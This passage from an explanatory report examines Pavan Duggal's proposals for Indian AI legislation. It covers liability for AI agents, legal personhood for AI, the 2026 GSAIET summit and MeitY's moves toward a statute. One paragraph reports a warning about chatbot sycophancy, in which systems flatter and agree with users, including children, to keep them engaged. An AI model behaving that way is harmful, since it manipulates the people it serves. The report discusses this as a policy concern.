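Duggal's later proposals go further than the ten principles. By the May 2026 Forum, the Doctrine had grown to include fifteen doctrines on AI agents alone, a five-tier "liability stack", and a compulsory recorder for the more autonomous systems, with logs kept for two to seven years. Digital Terminal doesn't explain the five tiers. The recorder would help in the bank case, since the log could show whether the developer's model misread the invoice or the bank had switched off a check.

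One of the texts from the Forum would also reverse the burden of proof in cases of AI harm, so companies would have to show they were not at fault. The later Global South document instead mentions a reversed burden for foreign AI providers. In the bank case, that would help the customer against this developer, but not against an Indian company selling an identical agent.

The same document places liability on those who derive the principal benefit from an AI agent and exercise principal control over it. This works when one company does both. Here the bank chose how much the agent could spend, the developer controlled how it read invoices, and both made money from the agent. A court would need a way to weigh one kind of control against the other.

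### Legal personhood for AI

The Liability Attribution principle includes the AI system itself among those that might be responsible. This only makes sense if the system has legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties and to be sued. Duggal supports a limited form of personhood for AI. In his Udemy profile, he compares it to the personhood of companies and says its purpose is clear liability, not rights like those of human beings.

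The comparison has some force. Someone injured by a faulty car can sue the manufacturer without finding out which engineer made the mistake, because the company is a single defendant that stands in for thousands of people. Several companies may also have shaped an AI agent, including a model developer, a software firm that adapted the model and a bank that set its limits. If the agent were a legal person, the customer could sue it and leave those companies to divide the liability among themselves.

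Personhood also doesn't have to be all or nothing. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has noted that different kinds of legal person can have different rights and obligations. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission thought it unclear whether any current system was advanced enough to warrant the status, but expected the option to get more attention if AI progressed quickly.

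The main objection is that an AI with legal personhood could shield the people behind it from liability. The law firm Burges Salmon lists this as a possible drawback, and Clifford Chance, another law firm, warns that humans could escape responsibility too easily. In the bank case, the customer might win a judgment for 1 million rupees against an agent that owns nothing, while the bank and the developer argue that the responsible party has already lost in court.

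Whether this happens depends on two choices that Duggal's short statement leaves open. The first is whether the agent's liability replaces that of the companies or is added to it. An employee and an employer can both be liable for the employee's wrong, so holding the agent liable wouldn't automatically clear the companies. The second is who funds the agent. Compulsory insurance or a minimum reserve would give the customer something to collect, though a legislature could require the bank to carry the same insurance without making the agent a person.

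Shruti Rajagopalan criticises the comparison with companies more deeply in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents, and that the real problem is enforcement. Law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers, but all acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts by itself, and sometimes no identifiable human fills that role.

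This is a serious problem for Duggal's proposal. A company can answer for harm because it has directors and accounts, not just because the law calls it a person. In England, it must also register and disclose who controls it before it gets limited liability. A legislature could require a named officer for every AI agent as well. But if a customer can find and sue that officer, most of the benefit comes from the officer, and it is harder to say what the agent's own personhood adds.

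Duggal does not appear to have replied directly to either objection. His closest known response came at the May 2026 Forum, where he rejected the "algorithm did it" defence and argued that the more autonomy people give an AI system, the more accountable they should be for it. If that rule applied alongside limited personhood, the bank and the developer couldn't escape accountability by blaming the agent. But Digital Terminal's account of the Forum doesn't mention personhood, so it's unclear whether he still wants both.

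The rule against the defence doesn't require AI to be a person. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). In the bank case, such a law would stop both companies from blaming the agent, but the court would still have to decide how to divide the 1 million rupees between them.

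## The 2026 summit and the call for an Indian AI law

The second GSAIET took place at the India International Centre in New Delhi in June 2026, with the Hub again among the three organisers. It was probably held on or shortly before 19 June, when the news magazine The Week published an account that did not give the day. Digital Terminal reported that the summit happened "today", but its report is undated.

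The 2026 summit was smaller than the first. Digital Terminal lists 15 speakers, compared with more than 40 in 2025. Only one, Peter Knoope of the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, has a listed affiliation outside India, although one of the summit's aims was to bridge the Global North and the Global South. The summit had two panels, one on AI governance and one on cybersecurity. Liability had its own session in 2025 but not in 2026, though Digital Terminal says the discussions covered it.

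Duggal told the summit that the task had moved from stating principles to turning them into "operative law". Saakshar Duggal was then the only speaker in a session on progress with the New Delhi Accord, but neither report describes any progress.

The participants adopted a GSAIET 2026 Outcome Document, which is supposed to record their shared positions. No text has been found, and Digital Terminal doesn't list its recommendations. The Week reports a consensus that people should keep oversight of AI and that AI should support human judgement, not replace it. The document may include a similar position, but it would be too broad to give a legislature much guidance.

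The organisers also promised a book of the 2026 proceedings, which was still only planned when Digital Terminal wrote about the summit. The 2025 volume contains papers, keynote transcripts and session reports, according to Cyberlaw Books.

### The speakers' concerns

According to The Week, Duggal opened the discussions by calling for a comprehensive AI law to replace India's fragmented regulation. Other speakers raised more specific problems, and a new statute would help with some of those problems much more than others.

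Amar Patnaik, a former member of the upper house of Parliament, was worried about purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation should use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them. For example, a hospital might collect scans to treat patients and later let a company train a diagnostic model on them. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 already ties consent to a specified purpose, so the difficulty is mostly enforcement, because patients are unlikely to find out what happened to their scans.

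Patnaik also said that many AI systems lack transparent audit trails. A statute could help more with this problem by requiring companies to record which data went into a model and what the model did. Those records would also help a regulator catch the hospital.

Zoheb Amin, whom The Week calls a techno-legal expert, was concerned about children using AI without a strong regulatory framework. He wanted AI systems to have built-in safeguards, and he wanted parents and teachers to remain central to decisions. Drishyaa Duggal warned that sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily, could enable manipulation.

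Sycophancy is hard to regulate because encouragement is often useful. A maths tutor that praises a child's effort validates her, and so does a companion app that tries to keep her using it by agreeing with everything she says. A law would need a test to distinguish the two, perhaps based on the harm to the child or the company's intent. The Week reports no proposal for such a test.

Prasanto Roy, a senior adviser at FTI Consulting, argued that India needs its own AI for critical sectors, where a foreign supplier or government could otherwise cut off or disrupt a vital system. He acknowledged that India is far behind in making chips and other AI hardware. An AI law can't fix that, and if it barred foreign systems from running, say, the power grid, the grid operator might end up with a worse system unless there were a good domestic alternative.

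Saakshar Duggal, who closed the discussions, cautioned that regulation alone wouldn't be enough and that implementation mattered too.

### Rajiv Mani's two speeches

Rajiv Mani, the law ministry's legislative secretary, inaugurated the 2025 and 2026 summits, and his message seems to have changed. Digital Terminal reported that in 2025 he focused on self-regulation and called minimal enabling regulation the way forward, to stop people from misusing technology against nations, societies and individuals. In 2026 he stressed an urgent need for binding legal frameworks and said that accountability, transparency and effective regulation must accompany innovation.

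The two positions could be compatible, since minimal regulation is still binding and a short statute with a few firm duties would fit both speeches. The clearest difference is that self-regulation was central to the 2025 speech but is missing from the account of the 2026 one.

Both accounts are brief paraphrases, and The Week doesn't mention Mani's 2026 speech. It is therefore hard to tell whether Mani's view changed or the summaries emphasized different points. Mani's department drafts bills for the government, but AI policy belongs mainly to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), so MeitY's position matters more.

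### From guidelines to a possible statute

In November 2025, MeitY said that India didn't need a standalone AI law (Pattanaik, 2026, *From Guidelines to Law*). The government relied on existing statutes and on its AI Governance Guidelines, which set out broad principles such as trust and putting people first. Under a principle of this kind, a company should be accountable for its system but can decide how. A binding rule might instead require the company to keep logs for two years or face a fine.

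Akshaya Suresh, a partner at the law firm JSA, says in the firm's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) that relying on current law avoids overlapping compliance burdens that could slow innovation, particularly in a developing economy trying to spread the use of AI. A bank that uses an algorithm to assess loan applicants, for example, already answers to the central bank and has duties under data protection law, and a separate AI regulator might ask it for much the same audit in a third format.

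Suresh also describes the government's approach as "techno-legal", meaning it combines legal duties with technical controls built into the systems. For deepfakes, the law could require labels, and software could attach them automatically.

Existing law can also support binding rules on AI. In February 2026, the government amended its rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Platforms must now remove deepfakes and other unlawful synthetic content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. The definition of synthetic content excludes routine editing and good-faith educational work.

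Pattanaik sees two weaknesses in depending on such rules. The first is that a single ministry can make them without a vote in Parliament and reverse them just as easily. In March 2024, MeitY told AI companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after the industry objected.

The second is that nearly all the rules apply to platforms and private companies, not to the state. Pattanaik's example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because a state computer system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. No law required an official to explain the decision or recheck it. This is a stronger argument for a statute than the age of the Information Technology Act, because faster rules for platforms would not have helped her.

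The Supreme Court has left this gap to the government. On 13 August 2026, it declined to hear a request for judicial guidelines on how the central and state governments use AI, and asked the central government to consider the matter (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*).

By then the government's position had changed. According to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026), a new government body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing in April to argue for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. In June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said a new legal framework might be necessary because the current law long predates modern AI.

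The clearest statement came on 3 July from S. Krishnan, the IT secretary and MeitY's most senior civil servant. The Pioneer quotes him as saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He thought existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes but might not remain so. He said officials could prepare a draft, but he wouldn't predict when a law might emerge.

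Later that month Krishnan said he wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" that didn't stifle innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He also pointed out that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some of the most capable ("frontier") models. This somewhat supports Roy's worry about foreign suppliers.

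On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) describes it as the foundation of India's future regulatory framework. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* reports that the paper was to cover safety, deepfakes, psychological risks and skills. Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

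The paper had not appeared by 6 December 2026, about four weeks after it was due. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). No draft bill has been found. After a consultation, the government would still have to write a bill and get it through both houses of Parliament.

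### Duggal's case for a statute and a new authority

In September 2026, Duggal's main argument against relying on voluntary guidelines was that people in India tend to act only when the law compels them and that such guidelines often achieve little (Chundawat, 2026, *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty*). He wanted dedicated legislation that would also cover AI agents, and thought it could set a standard for the Global South.

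He had given an example in a May interview with the news agency ANI. NewKerala's *India Needs Dedicated AI Law to Tackle Emerging Risks* (2026) quotes him calling India's 2013 cybersecurity policy "a mere paper tiger" that nobody implemented. One failed policy is weak evidence for a claim about a whole country. The example also doesn't show whether the policy failed because it was voluntary or because no one had the money and staff to carry it out, which could make a statute fail too.

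In the same interview, Duggal proposed a National AI Accountability Authority to make "all AI algorithms accountable to law" and give people effective remedies for harm. The customer whose bank's agent paid a fraudster might be able to complain to a specialist body instead of suing two companies, one of them abroad. NewKerala's report doesn't say whether the Authority could investigate on its own initiative, order compensation or ban a system.

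The word "all" is also too broad, since it covers spam filters as well as systems that decide who gets a loan. Duggal says in the same interview that he wants minimal regulation and that over-regulation would be "overkill". An authority with a duty to supervise every algorithm would be hard to keep minimal. Pattanaik suggests borrowing the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act, which applies the heaviest duties to uses that could do the most harm. Duggal could adopt that design without giving up the Authority, though he also warns against blindly following foreign models.

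Suresh's concern about overlap applies here too. Duggal's AI Accountability Framework, from earlier in 2026, proposed a separate AI board for each sector. He hasn't explained whether the Authority would replace those boards or supervise them. If it did neither, the bank in this example could face the central bank, the data protection board, a banking AI board and the Authority over one payment.

He also asked for a cybersecurity law and clear rules on data localisation (keeping certain data inside the country). Localisation may help Indian authorities reach the data, but it doesn't stop a company from misusing it in India.

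### The Global South architecture

In May 2026 Duggal also convened an online meeting, the Second Global South Artificial Intelligence Law and Governance Dialogue. Its participants adopted what they called a legal architecture for AI, in which they asked each country in the Global South to pass a dedicated AI statute. Digital Terminal names Duggal as convenor and doesn't mention the Hub, so there is no basis for counting the dialogue as a Hub activity.

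The architecture has a national statute at the top, policies for sectors such as health, finance and elections below it, and "living standards" at the bottom that experts can update without amending the law. This is more practical than the Duggal Doctrine's general call for flexible regulation because it separates lasting rules from technical detail.

Seven principles apply across the layers. Most concern control over foreign technology and the protection of local culture, including a ban on taking personal, cultural or indigenous data without consent. Individuals can consent to the use of their own medical records, but it is harder to say who could consent for a language with millions of speakers, or what should happen if two communities share a tradition and only one agrees.

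The participants also planned a model law that any legislature could adapt, preferably within nine months, and a compact on mutual legal assistance that would be ready for signature within a year. Under such a compact, a regulator in Uganda might accept an Indian audit of an AI system and share evidence about its developer.

A drafting committee of 15 to 21 members was due within thirty days, so by the end of June, but it is unclear whether it formed. Digital Terminal's report on the June summit refers to "continuing work on model legislative frameworks" but doesn't mention a committee or name anyone doing the work.

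No state has to act on any of this. Governments can sign the architecture, whose aims Duggal called "commitments". A judge of the Karnataka High Court and officials from India and Uganda spoke at the dialogue, but Digital Terminal names no government that has signed.

### Evidence of influence on Indian policy

Duggal has some access to the Indian government. Mani spoke at both summits, and Manoj Kumar, an additional secretary in the same department, spoke at the Global South dialogue. But no official statement, committee appointment or government document has turned up that credits Duggal, the Hub or either summit with a change in AI policy.

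The order of events doesn't show whether Duggal influenced the government. Krishnan's statement came about two weeks after the June summit, but the government's AI group was already planning to push for a legal framework in April, before both the summit and Duggal's May interview. But Duggal had presented ten principles for AI legislation in July 2025, so the April plan doesn't rule out earlier influence.

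The officials' stated reasons are mostly the age of India's IT law, the spread of deepfakes and changed thinking abroad. Pavan Duggal makes some of the same points, but so do many others. The consultation paper is also meant to cover psychological risks, which was Drishyaa Duggal's subject at the summit. Without a citation or a record of a submission, this overlap shows only a shared interest.
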